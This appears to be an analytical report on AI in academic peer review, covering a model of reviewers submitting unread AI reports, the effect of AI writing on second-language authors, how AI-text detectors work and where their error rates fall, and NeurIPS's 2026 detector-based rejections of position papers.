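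ICML also assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies at random. The policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of reviewers who chose to use AI with those who did not. But many reviewers broke the rules, so the effect of the policy is likely to be smaller than the effect of AI use. The result does suggest that a journal would gain little from announcing a ban and doing nothing else.

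Some uses of AI leave the judgment to the reviewer. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes one at ICLR 2025, where organisers sent reviewers a language model's feedback on more than 20,000 reviews they had already written. It reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews.

### More willing reviewers, fewer readers

If AI makes reviewing easier, journals might expect to find reviewers more quickly. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models why this could be bad news. Each potential reviewer has three choices:

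- decline, which is worth 0
- accept and read the paper, which is worth R + ψ − c
- accept and submit an AI report without reading, which is worth R + ψγ

R, a negative number, is the basic burden of accepting an invitation and meeting its deadline. ψ is the reward for appearing to have done a proper review, such as the editor's good opinion. The effort of reading, c, is lower for more conscientious people. γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how plausible an AI report looks to the editor.

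An AI report becomes worth submitting when R + ψγ reaches 0, that is, when γ = −R/ψ. In Hakobyan's main example, R is −0.08 and ψ is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 0.32. Below it, only people willing to read the paper accept, those whose c is at most 0.17. Once γ reaches 0.32, everyone else accepts too and lets a model write the report.

In this example, 125 of 1,000 potential reviewers are willing to read the paper. Before the threshold, only those 125 agree to review. At the threshold, all 1,000 agree, but only the same 125 read it. A journal that picks two of the 1,000 at random then has a 77% chance that neither has read the paper. As AI reports become still more plausible, some of the 125 also stop reading.

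In the model, authors benefit from this change. They compete by polishing their papers, which takes effort but can't raise the total number of acceptances. Polish impresses only reviewers who read the papers, so authors polish less when fewer reviewers read them. Editors are worse off because they learn less about which papers are good.

Hakobyan concludes that past the threshold, editors should monitor reviews for AI and accept a larger share of papers. If monitoring removes half of the AI reports in the example, the share of remaining reports from people who read the paper rises from 12.5% to 22%. But this makes polishing worthwhile again, so authors do more of it and end up worse off. Because Hakobyan requires that reforms not harm authors, the editor makes up for this by accepting more papers. Before the threshold, the best policy is usually to accept a smaller share of papers and not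 monitor reviews.

### What the advice depends on

The looser acceptance rate compensates authors but does not improve the journal. In the model, it lowers the average quality of accepted papers. An editor who felt no obligation to protect authors from the burden of extra polishing would have no reason to offer it. Hakobyan defends the condition by arguing that authors could submit elsewhere, but the model has only one journal and a fixed number of submissions. A real journal that accepted more papers would probably attract more of them.

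The model also assumes that AI reports are pure noise, which was a strong assumption in April 2026 and is harder to defend now. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found AI reviews better than strong human ones on every measure it used, although *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found that four models caught only 17–61% of flaws planted in published papers. If an AI report is informative, an editor loses less when a reviewer submits one, and may lose nothing.

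In the model, a reviewer's effort is all or nothing, but a real reviewer might skim the paper and ask an AI to check the statistics. Hakobyan acknowledges that allowing partial effort would turn the sudden jump into a gradual change. The advice to loosen acceptance would then hold only if review quality still fell sharply.

Another assumption is that reviewers decide what to do as if nobody will check, so monitoring doesn't deter anyone. By Hakobyan's formulas, if reviewers expected a 50% chance of detection and the small penalty in the example, the threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.84. Monitoring would then prevent many AI reports instead of just filtering them out, and an editor might not need to do much else. The violations at ICML suggest that real reviewers fall somewhere between these cases.

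The predicted rush of willing reviewers has not appeared at journals such as the *International Journal of Public Health*, where very few invited scientists agree to review. Many researchers may be unwilling to report on a paper they haven't read, however easy that becomes, or they may receive too many invitations. The problem in the model could still arise on a smaller scale if a growing share of the few who accept plan not to read the paper.

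Hakobyan does not cover editorial triage, so the advice to accept more papers does not mean that editors should send more papers to review. If reviews become less informative, editors have more reason to read carefully at triage, because reviewers are less likely to stop the weak papers that get through.

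## Does AI writing help researchers who work in a second language?

Before language models, researchers who struggled with English had to find a colleague willing to help, pay an editor or risk rejection. This burden fell mainly on second-language authors, meaning researchers who write in English but have another first language. How much a language model helps them depends on what problems their English was causing and on how editors and reviewers react to the corrected text.

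### What writing in English cost before ChatGPT

In 2021, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities who had each published at least one English-language paper as first author. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023) reports the results. Among those who had published only one such paper, researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, took about 51% longer than native speakers to write a paper, and those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan and Nepal, took about 30% longer. Both groups estimated that they would write faster in their own language than native speakers did in English, so they were not simply slow writers.

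Of the same one-paper researchers, 38% in the moderate group and 36% in the low group said a journal had rejected a paper of theirs because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% of each group said journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

*Science over language* (2024), an essay on language bias in publishing, cites the survey as showing that language-related rejections are 2.6 times as frequent for second-language authors. But the survey counted researchers who had ever had such a rejection, not rejected papers. It also relied on authors' own accounts of why journals turned them down, and a rejection letter may mention the English alongside more serious problems. However, the survey may understate the burden, because it missed anyone who had given up on research or had never managed to publish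 in English.

Money also affected who got help with their English. Japanese researchers often paid for professional editing, while researchers from poorer countries with low English proficiency neither paid an editor nor asked someone to edit as a favour for most of their papers. These researchers have the most to gain from a free tool, and Amano and colleagues urge journals to allow AI for proofreading.

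### Why a gap in rejections does not prove bias

In a 2020 survey of Colombian biologists, *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, 43.5% reported rejections or revisions because of their English grammar or style. The survey had no comparison group of native speakers, so, as the article notes, it can't show that second-language authors fare worse. Even a comparison would not show that editors are biased.

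Suppose a journal desk-rejects 40% of well-funded studies and 70% of poorly funded ones, regardless of the quality of the English. If 80% of the papers from English-speaking countries are well funded, the journal rejects 46% of them. If only 40% of the papers from elsewhere are well funded, it rejects 58% of those. The gap of 12 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in funding. Equal rejection rates wouldn't prove fairness either, because one group might be sending better papers and having some of them rejected out of prejudice.

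The linguist Ken Hyland has called linguistic injustice in publishing a "myth", arguing that reviewers can separate a paper's language from its scholarship and that journals seldom reject papers for language alone. To test this, researchers have to change a paper's English without changing the research.

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tried this with four abstracts about speech and language. One Chinese speaker translated each abstract into Chinese and another translated it back. The researchers then adjusted the result to make the English noticeably non-standard while keeping the content unchanged. One version has the phrase "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars rated the scientific quality of the abstracts without knowing who wrote them.

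Abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Only 53 people rated abstracts, and a survey error showed half the participants all four abstracts in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. One of these got clearly lower ratings in non-standard English and the other did not. Across the two, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The researchers call their results inconclusive, and they didn't check whether readers understood both versions equally well.

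The experiment by Feld and colleagues is firmer evidence that experts think better of the same research when it is written in better English. But the language editors also made the papers clearer, so the experts may have been rewarding clarity rather than penalising foreign-sounding English.

### Who writes more with AI?

If some readers mark papers down for harmless language mistakes, cheap editing removes a penalty unrelated to the science. Second-language authors have taken up AI tools. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, analysed over two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 4% to 19% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 6% to 17% in papers from English-speaking ones. The few per cent detected before ChatGPT's release are presumably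 mostly measurement error.

The increase was generally larger in countries where people speak less English. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, it was 10 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands. It was also larger for researchers with fewer publications and for those at lower-ranked universities.

These authors also seem to gain the most output. Kusumegi and colleagues' study of preprints, which found that authors posted more papers after they began using AI, also split the increase by authors' names and institutions:

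| Increase in preprints after adopting AI | arXiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 46.2% |

On bioRxiv, the increase for the first group was 89.3%. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater effort of writing in a second language, and expect a growing share of scientific papers to come from countries where English is not the main language.

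A name is a poor guide to first language, however. Authors with Asian names who worked in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia gained about as much as those in Asia, except on bioRxiv. Many of them may also write in a second language, but some surely grew up speaking English. The two groups in the table may differ in career stage or pressure to publish, too.

Preprints do not need an editor's approval, so these gains might not have carried over to journals. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, checked this for 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. In the October 2026 version of their study, researchers whose abstracts showed signs of AI use published 72% more journal articles in 2025 than similar researchers whose abstracts did not. The gains were largest for early-career researchers and for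 those in countries whose languages differ most from English. The average prestige of the journals they published in rose by only about 1%.

The 72% may be too high. Researchers had to keep publishing after 2022 to show signs of AI in their abstracts, so the AI group leaves out people who stopped. But the result makes it hard to argue that the extra manuscripts are all rejected.

Researchers can publish more papers without each manuscript having a better chance of acceptance. If a researcher submits six papers a year instead of four and journals still accept one in four, the average number accepted per year rises from 1 to 1.5, even though editors have not become fairer. Researchers need data on submissions to find out whether AI helps a paper get past an editor.

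### The gap at *Organization Science*

In Gartenberg and colleagues' data on *Organization Science*, AI writing did not narrow the 32-point gap in desk rejections between teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries and other teams. The table gives the approximate chance of rejection at each stage, calculated by adding up the study's estimates. The figures for rejection after review cover only papers that passed triage.

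| | Desk rejection, AI score 0% | Desk rejection, AI score 100% | Rejection after review, AI score 0% | Rejection after review, AI score 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one author in an English-speaking country | 28% | 47% | 69% | 80% |
| No author in an English-speaking country | 60% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

Heavy AI writing is associated with about the same increase in desk rejections for both kinds of team. The study's estimate of AI's effect on the gap between them is −0.6 points, with a standard error of 4.4. AI might therefore have narrowed the gap by up to 9 points or widened it by up to 8, but it did not come close to closing it.

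After review, the AI penalty remains for teams with someone in an English-speaking country and disappears for the others. This may be because second-language authors more often use AI to translate or correct their own text, which makes AI prose a weaker sign of poor research. Editors had also already rejected nearly 80% of the heavily AI-written papers from teams with no one in an English-speaking country, so the few that remained may have been unusually good. The difference between the two kinds of team is imprecise and could be anywhere from 1 to 27 points.

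Among papers that editors sent to review, those from teams outside English-speaking countries were about 8 percentage points more likely to be rejected. If editors had held these teams to a higher standard at triage, their reviewed papers should have done better than others. The result is therefore some evidence against harsher treatment at triage, unless reviewers and senior editors shared the same prejudice. The evidence is weak because it compares average papers, while a biased standard matters most for borderline ones.

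The comparison is also a crude way to study language. Gartenberg and colleagues count the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, South Africa and New Zealand as English-speaking, so an American working in Paris with French co-authors belongs to a team outside English-speaking countries, while a researcher who moved from Beijing to Ohio doesn't. Correcting the English also wouldn't change other differences between the two kinds of team, such as their topics and methods.

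Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that "AI is not leveling the playing field". Their data support this for heavy AI writing, but provide little evidence about the use that Amano and colleagues had in mind. An author who writes a paper and then has a model correct the grammar may well score below 15%, as the editors' own lightly copyedited editorial did. Gartenberg and colleagues would then count that author as having had almost no help. A better test would check whether the gap between the two kinds of team has narrowed since 2022 across all submissions, whatever their AI scores.

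### "You cannot sound like GPT"

AI editing may also fail to help if readers learn to recognise it. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) examined 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. It grouped authors' countries by whether US universities would normally require applicants from those countries to take an English test. Papers with more authors from countries where the test is required got lower scores, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it, although reviewers did not see authors' names.

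After ChatGPT's release, these differences shrank a little, but most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The exception was authors at Chinese institutions, whose papers no longer got lower scores than others. This was an early test, because only the ICLR 2024 papers could have been written with ChatGPT.

Lepp and Smith call the differences bias. They controlled for reviewers' other criticisms, such as doubts about accuracy or novelty, which makes weaker research a less likely explanation. But they had no independent measure of how clear the papers were, so some of the criticism of clarity may have been deserved.

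Their interviews are better evidence of prejudice. They spoke to 13 researchers whose first language isn't English, most of whom had reviewed for the conference, and to one area chair. Interviewees said they used to recognise second-language authors by missing plurals, wrong tenses and long sentences, and several admitted they trusted such papers less. Once ChatGPT had removed the mistakes, they looked for words such as "delve" and flowery phrasing. One reviewer said that a paper mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression, partly because non-native speakers use the tool more.

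Another reviewer asked, "if you can't make your writing right, then how can I trust you?" She then remembered that she had just said much the same about grammatical errors, laughed, and said, "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!"

Authors knew about this suspicion and spent some of the time the tool saved trying to remove signs of AI from their text. A few had also lost human help. One said senior students and supervisors used to correct the writing, but now comment only on the larger points and leave the grammar to the author.

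Fourteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also took place in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be harder to recognise. But the complaint also appears outside that one conference. Kucirkova, a professor in Norway, writes in *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem* that a reviewer told her she "did not sound like a human".

A reviewer can distrust AI prose without being prejudiced against foreigners. Heavily AI-written papers did worse at *Organization Science* and at ICLR, so a reviewer might reasonably read them more carefully. The distrust becomes prejudice when the reviewer infers from the style where the author comes from and thinks less of the research because of the author's origin. Even a reviewer without that prejudice will suspect second-language authors more often, because those authors use AI more.

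Careful editing can reduce the risk. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a randomised trial that simulated peer review, found that AI-generated abstracts did at least as well as human-written ones if authors edited them carefully. But one of the ICLR reviewers pointed out that second-language authors often don't notice ChatGPT's odd phrases. Careful editing may therefore be hardest for the authors who most need the help.

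AI also makes their prose more like American English. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, studied 5.65 million articles with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. AI-assisted articles became more similar to American ones in the same field and year than other articles did, especially when all the authors worked in countries whose languages are very different from English. The measure of similarity, based on titles and abstracts, reflects subject as well as style, so some of the change may be in what people study. The researchers leave open whether this is "genuine inclusion" or a deeper dependence on one standard.

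### When is it fair to reject a paper for its English?

Editors have good reason to reject a paper that readers can't follow. Every reviewer and reader has to work out what it means, and a misreading can spread into later research. Lepp and Smith found that about one in six review criteria at 56 leading science and engineering publications concerned clarity.

But clarity and fluency are different. "Ten patient was excluded because of infection" is ungrammatical, but its meaning is clear. "We excluded patients with infection only" is grammatical, but it could mean either that infection was the only reason for exclusion or that patients with an infection and another illness stayed in the study. An editor who cares about the science should query the second sentence and ignore the mistake in the first, but a preference for fluent English leads to the opposite response.

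The best argument for demanding fluency is that careless prose suggests careless research, particularly now that anyone can fix their prose for free. One of the ICLR reviewers made this argument about authors who hadn't used Grammarly, a program that corrects English. It may have some merit, but mistakes in a second language often aren't due to carelessness. The argument also assumes that authors can use AI without being punished for it. A journal that insists on native-sounding English but distrusts AI-corrected text leaves second-language authors with little choice but to pay for a human editor, which many can't afford.

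A fairer policy is to judge the research first and ask for language editing only once the journal has decided to accept the paper. If a journal accepts 10 of every 100 submissions, at most 10 papers need editing instead of all 100. When unclear passages prevent an editor from judging the research, the editor can return the paper and identify them. Someone also has to check the edited version, because a language editor or a language model can change the meaning while correcting the grammar.

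Reviewers would still see the unedited English and might mark the research down for it. The American Society for Microbiology's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* (2025) calls self-awareness the most effective remedy and also recommends that reviewers follow criteria set in advance. The ICLR interviews make self-awareness look less promising, since one reviewer said of her reaction to AI prose, "I know it is kind of unfair", but had it anyway. Separate criteria for whether the methods are sound and whether the text is understandable would at least make it harder for her to let one judgment decide the other.

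## Is it fair to reject a manuscript because a detector says AI wrote it?

An AI-text detector can flag a sound paper because the author had a language model correct the English. It can also flag a paper written without AI because the author's style resembles a model's. Whether it is fair to reject either paper depends on how often the detector is wrong, which authors it wrongly flags, and what the author is supposed to have done wrong.

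### How a detector arrives at its score

The oldest kind of detector measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, and it mostly picks likely ones. A detector can run a finished text through a model and check how probable the model finds each word. The usual summary is called perplexity:

Perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

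Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If the probabilities are 1/10, 1/20, 1/10 and 1/20, the perplexity is about 14. The detector treats low perplexity as a sign that AI wrote the text.

Careful formal prose also has low perplexity. After "Participants gave written informed", almost any scientist could predict "consent". Researchers use such phrases because they are precise and journals expect them, and second-language authors may rely on them more because they know fewer alternatives. Pangram, which makes a detector of the same name, explains that perplexity-based detectors also tend to flag the Declaration of Independence. The text is so famous that it appears thousands of times in the models' training data, and the models can predict every word.

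A second kind of detector compares two measurements instead of using the raw probabilities. Binoculars, for example, compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable another model's predictions are under that same model. A paper about a rare fish contains words to which any model would assign low probability, which raises both numbers, so the unusual topic alone doesn't make the text look human.

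The third kind is a classifier, a model trained on examples of human and AI text. Pangram takes human texts from 2021 or earlier and generates an AI text to match each one in length, tone and topic. The classifier learns to tell the two apart, so it does not penalise predictable wording as such. But it learns whatever separates its human examples from its AI ones. If few of the human examples resemble a case report by a surgeon who learned English as an adult, the developers need to test the classifier on such reports.

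No AI detector can show an author the evidence as plagiarism software does. Plagiarism software displays the passage beside its source, so an author can explain that the match is a quotation. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that a detector returns a score, which nobody can check against anything.

The score can also depend on how much text the detector is given. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer, who says he never uses AI to write, reports that Pangram confidently classed a 300-word passage of his as entirely AI-written. When he entered the whole 5,000-word essay that contained it, he says, Pangram just as confidently classed everything as human. One essay can't show how often this happens, but a journal that checks only abstracts is relying on texts about as long as the 300-word passage.

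### What the 98% figure means

Much of the concern about second-language authors goes back to an early study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

At least one of the seven detectors in the study flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, or 97.8%. That figure is easy to mistake for the rate of a single detector, which was 61.2% on average. A school using one detector would have faced a rate near that average, which is still high. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, or 19.8%. A single detector flagged 5.2% of the American essays on average.

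Liang and colleagues suspected that plain, repetitive vocabulary was the cause, and tested this by having ChatGPT change the word choices. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate at which detectors flagged them fell to 11.8%. After it simplified the wording of the American essays, their rate rose to 56.7%. Because ChatGPT had reworded both sets, AI involvement can't explain why one rate fell and the other rose; the detectors were reacting to vocabulary.

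These numbers don't carry over to research papers in 2026. Most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the essays were exam answers, not edited manuscripts. The study's one result about science comes from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, which authors had to submit before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the main language had lower perplexity than the others, even at similar review ratings. Detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing may therefore falsely flag these authors more often, but the researchers didn't measure this.

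### The same text before and after a human editor

Another weakness of the TOEFL comparison is that the two groups differed in age and answered different questions. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoid this by comparing each text before and after editing. They obtained 135,389 documents from Wordvice, a company that sells English editing. Each document was by a second-language writer and came in two versions, the original and one edited by a native speaker. They ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions.

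Of these documents, 104,752 dated from 2018–2022, so the researchers could assume that people had written them and count every flag as a false positive. The table shows six of the 13 detectors.

| Detector | Kind | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
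| LastDE+ | Comparison of probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison between models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The false positive rate for the same human-written texts ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Paying for editing that involved no AI would have more than halved a writer's risk of a false flag from MAGE, but raised the risk with LastDE+ from one in five to more than one in four.

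The extreme figures need careful interpretation. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same cut-off of 0.5 for all of them. A detector that flags everything at that cut-off is useless there but might do better at another. The 0% for Binoculars doesn't show that it works well, because the study included no AI-written texts, and a program that never flagged anything would also score 0%.

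Other features limit what a journal can conclude from the study. Only 53% of the documents came from academic editing, while 38% were admissions essays. All the originals were by second-language writers, so the study can't show whether native speakers would fare better. The researchers didn't test commercial detectors such as Pangram, which journals are more likely to buy. One of the three authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which has an interest in persuading journals that a flag on an edited manuscript may mean nothing. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and it would be hard to produce such large differences between detectors by selectively reporting a few cases. But it would be good for people with no stake in the editing business to repeat the test.

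### Keeping up with new models

A journal could try to solve the problem by choosing a detector with few false positives, but it would then have to keep checking that the detector still catches AI text, because authors switch models. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts from 2009–2018. Each model first reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them.

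The researchers trained their own classifiers on these texts and set each cut-off so that it flagged 1% of human-written abstracts. Classifiers trained on a model's rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of that model's rewrites. In practice, though, journals receive manuscripts written with a new model before anyone has collected examples of its prose. For 18 of 20 later models, classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of rewrites. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% and 3.8%.

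Those two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. The failures therefore came with particular versions rather than building up gradually as the detector aged. A journal might get good results from the same detector for a year and then miss almost everything written with one new release, without any visible sign of the change.

Journals can combine detectors to catch more AI text, but this also flags more human-written work. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors, each of which met the 1% false-positive standard on its own, and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught nearly all AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³), so the errors partly overlapped.

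A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of rewrites by the most recent model. Stricter cut-offs reduced the 23 detectors' false flags to a similar level, but the detectors still missed about one in six of that model's rewrites. No version of the screen kept both false flags and misses low for every model.

The commercial detector, Pangram, flagged text far less readily than any of these. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the AI rewrites, depending on the model, even though the researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human. It missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

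A detector like this seldom flags an innocent author's manuscript, but a pass is weak evidence that the author didn't use AI. Among authors who break a journal's rule, it would catch some and miss others for reasons unrelated to how much AI they used or how good their research is. Some people would call that unfair too, but speed cameras also catch some offenders and miss others, and few drivers think they should escape a fine because another driver did.

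Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, which the company retired on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better or worse. The human abstracts had been public for years, so Pangram may have been trained on some of them. If so, its one error in 5,000 would understate its error rate on new manuscripts. The test also used finished abstracts from a selective journal rather than first submissions by authors who struggle with English.

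### Who gets the false flags

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal receives 700 human-written papers, 200 of them by people writing in a second language. The detector wrongly flags 5% of those 200 papers and only 0.2% of the other 500.

| Invented example | Human-written papers | False positive rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
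| Second-language authors | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Other authors | 500 | 0.2% | 1 |
| All authors | 700 | 1.6% | 11 |

Second-language authors wrote 29% of the papers and received 10 of the 11 false flags. An editor who saw only the overall false-flag rate of 1.6% might think the detector is fairly safe.

A flag is also less reliable for second-language authors. Suppose the journal also receives 300 AI-written papers, 100 from second-language authors and 200 from others, and the detector catches 90% of each group. It then correctly flags 90 papers from the first group and 180 from the second. One in ten flags on second-language authors is wrong (10 of 100), compared with one in 181 for the others. An editor who treated every flag as equally reliable would misjudge second-language authors, even without prejudice.

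Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes a proposal by Jabarian and Imas, the economists who audited Pangram and its competitors. An institution would first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors under that limit. This is sensible, but a cap on the average rate would not prevent the result in the table, because the invented detector would have passed a cap of 2%. The journal would have to apply the cap to each group separately, and it would need enough papers known to be written by people in each group to measure the rates.

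For the early detectors, a gap this large is, if anything, an underestimate. For Pangram there is little evidence of any gap, but there has also been little testing of the right kind. The Jabarian and Imas audit used blogs, reviews, news, novels and résumés, not research papers. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) relays an informal test from another blogger that found no flags among 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but a detector with a 2% false positive rate would produce no flags in 150 articles about 5% of the time.

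Characteristics other than first language could also affect whose writing gets flagged. Chambers and Kelley ran a 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is small, the detector is obsolete, and the researchers couldn't verify who was autistic. A journal would find a gap like this even harder to notice than one between countries, because authors don't state whether they are autistic when they submit.

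Detectors can also correctly identify AI's involvement in a manuscript but wrongly implicate authors who used it only to polish their own writing. In one study, researchers had ChatGPT polish letters published in a dermatology journal. Du and Koga (2025) recount in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* that detectors classed 97–100% of the originals as human. The study's researchers, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), report in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that detectors marked 75–85% of the polished letters as AI-generated, with no difference between authors in the United States and those in Asian countries where English is not the main language.

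A detector can treat polished text equally and still flag one group of authors more often. Suppose 40% of second-language authors and 10% of other authors have a model polish their own writing, and the detector flags 80% of polished papers from either group. It would flag 32% of the first group's papers and 8% of the second's. If the journal allows polishing, all of those flagged authors followed its rules.

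### 178 rejections at NeurIPS

In 2026 the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected papers submitted to its position paper track based on an AI detector's results, on a scale few venues had tried. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track's organisers explain what they did and why in NeurIPS (2026).

They required human authors to substantially write the final paper and to use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". But authors could use AI freely in the research behind the paper. On submission, they had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Under the policy, papers by authors who broke the rule might be desk-rejected.

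The organisers then ran Pangram on 969 submissions. At its default setting, Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250–350 words and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. The AI score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% means that it flagged every window, not that a model wrote every word. At this setting, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%, compared with 8.2% in the previous year's track.

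This was more than the organisers had expected, and they carried out several checks before acting:

- They ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, whose papers resemble position papers and predate ChatGPT. None scored even 50%.
- They reduced the windows to about 100 words, so that a few AI sentences would not taint a long stretch of human text. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.
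- They took passages from ten of the 2022 papers and had a model treat them in 12 ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the uses that the rule permitted, and did flag the clearly forbidden ones.
- They had a model complete passages from which they had cut the ending. Pangram never flagged a passage when the model had supplied 20% of it or less.

The second check shows how much a detector's results depend on settings that authors never see. Changing only the window length removed more than two thirds of the papers from the highest band. The organisers chose the setting that was more lenient to authors, under which only seven of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT reached 90%.

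They based the final decisions on the score and, for some papers, on other evidence:

| AI score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them in this range, or had another paper desk-rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use or had left out the declaration | Rejected | 22 |
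| 80–90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The first three rows add up to the 178 rejected papers, 18.4% of submissions. Their authors could not appeal "under standard circumstances". The other 123 papers, 12.7% of submissions, would also be rejected unless their authors showed by 15 June that they had followed the rule. So the conference offered an appeal only to authors against whom it had weaker evidence.

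To succeed, those authors had to provide an online version of the paper with its editing history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. The organisers said they might accept well-argued equivalents.

### Was the detector good enough for that?

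The tests on permitted uses are the weakest part of the case. They used only ten passages, and a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of properly copyedited texts would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time. The passages also came from papers that a conference had already accepted. A model would have to change more of the English in rough drafts by second-language authors. The dermatology letters show that polishing can trigger many flags, at least with other detectors.

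However, the organisers rejected a paper on the score alone only if Pangram flagged at least 90% of its windows. If Pangram made occasional random mistakes, a long human-written paper would almost never reach that level. It could do so only if something about the author's style or way of working set off the detector throughout. Ten passages by other people can't rule out this kind of error.

The results for the 159 older papers are better evidence. They used the default windows and the decisions used shorter ones, but the shorter windows lowered scores overall, so the difference probably didn't hurt authors. The organisers also cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that held for position papers, only about one of the 969 submissions would be wrongly flagged even if humans had written them all. Most of the 178 papers very probably contained far more AI writing than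 the rule allowed.

The extra conditions are harder to defend. Greater suspicion is reasonable when someone submits several solo papers with high scores, but the second row of the table also covers a paper whose co-author had a different paper rejected. If two papers both scored 85%, one set of authors would get a chance to explain and the other would not, because of a colleague's other paper.

The organisers did not report the rejections by country or first language, so outsiders cannot tell whether second-language authors were rejected at a higher rate. In their tests, the organisers classed translation by a model as "borderline permissible", which leaves an author who drafts in Korean and translates with AI unsure whether this is allowed.

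### Who has to prove what

A person accused of breaking a rule can usually expect the accuser to prove it, but the NeurIPS organisers deliberately put much of the burden of proof on authors. They argue that it is often impossible to tell someone who used AI heavily but responsibly from someone who didn't check the output. They also argue that author declarations had proved unreliable, given how many papers seemed to break the rule, and that volunteers should not have to do the work of drawing finer distinctions. Authors who use a lot of AI can keep records of how they used it.

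That argument is strongest for authors who know they are near the limit, and weaker for those the detector wrongly flags. An author who used no AI has no "before" and "after" to show, and may have written the paper in a program that saves no history. The rule, as the organisers quote it, required a declaration but did not require authors to keep drafts. The organisers expect such records to become normal, and a conference that told authors in advance to keep them would have a better claim to enforce the requirement.

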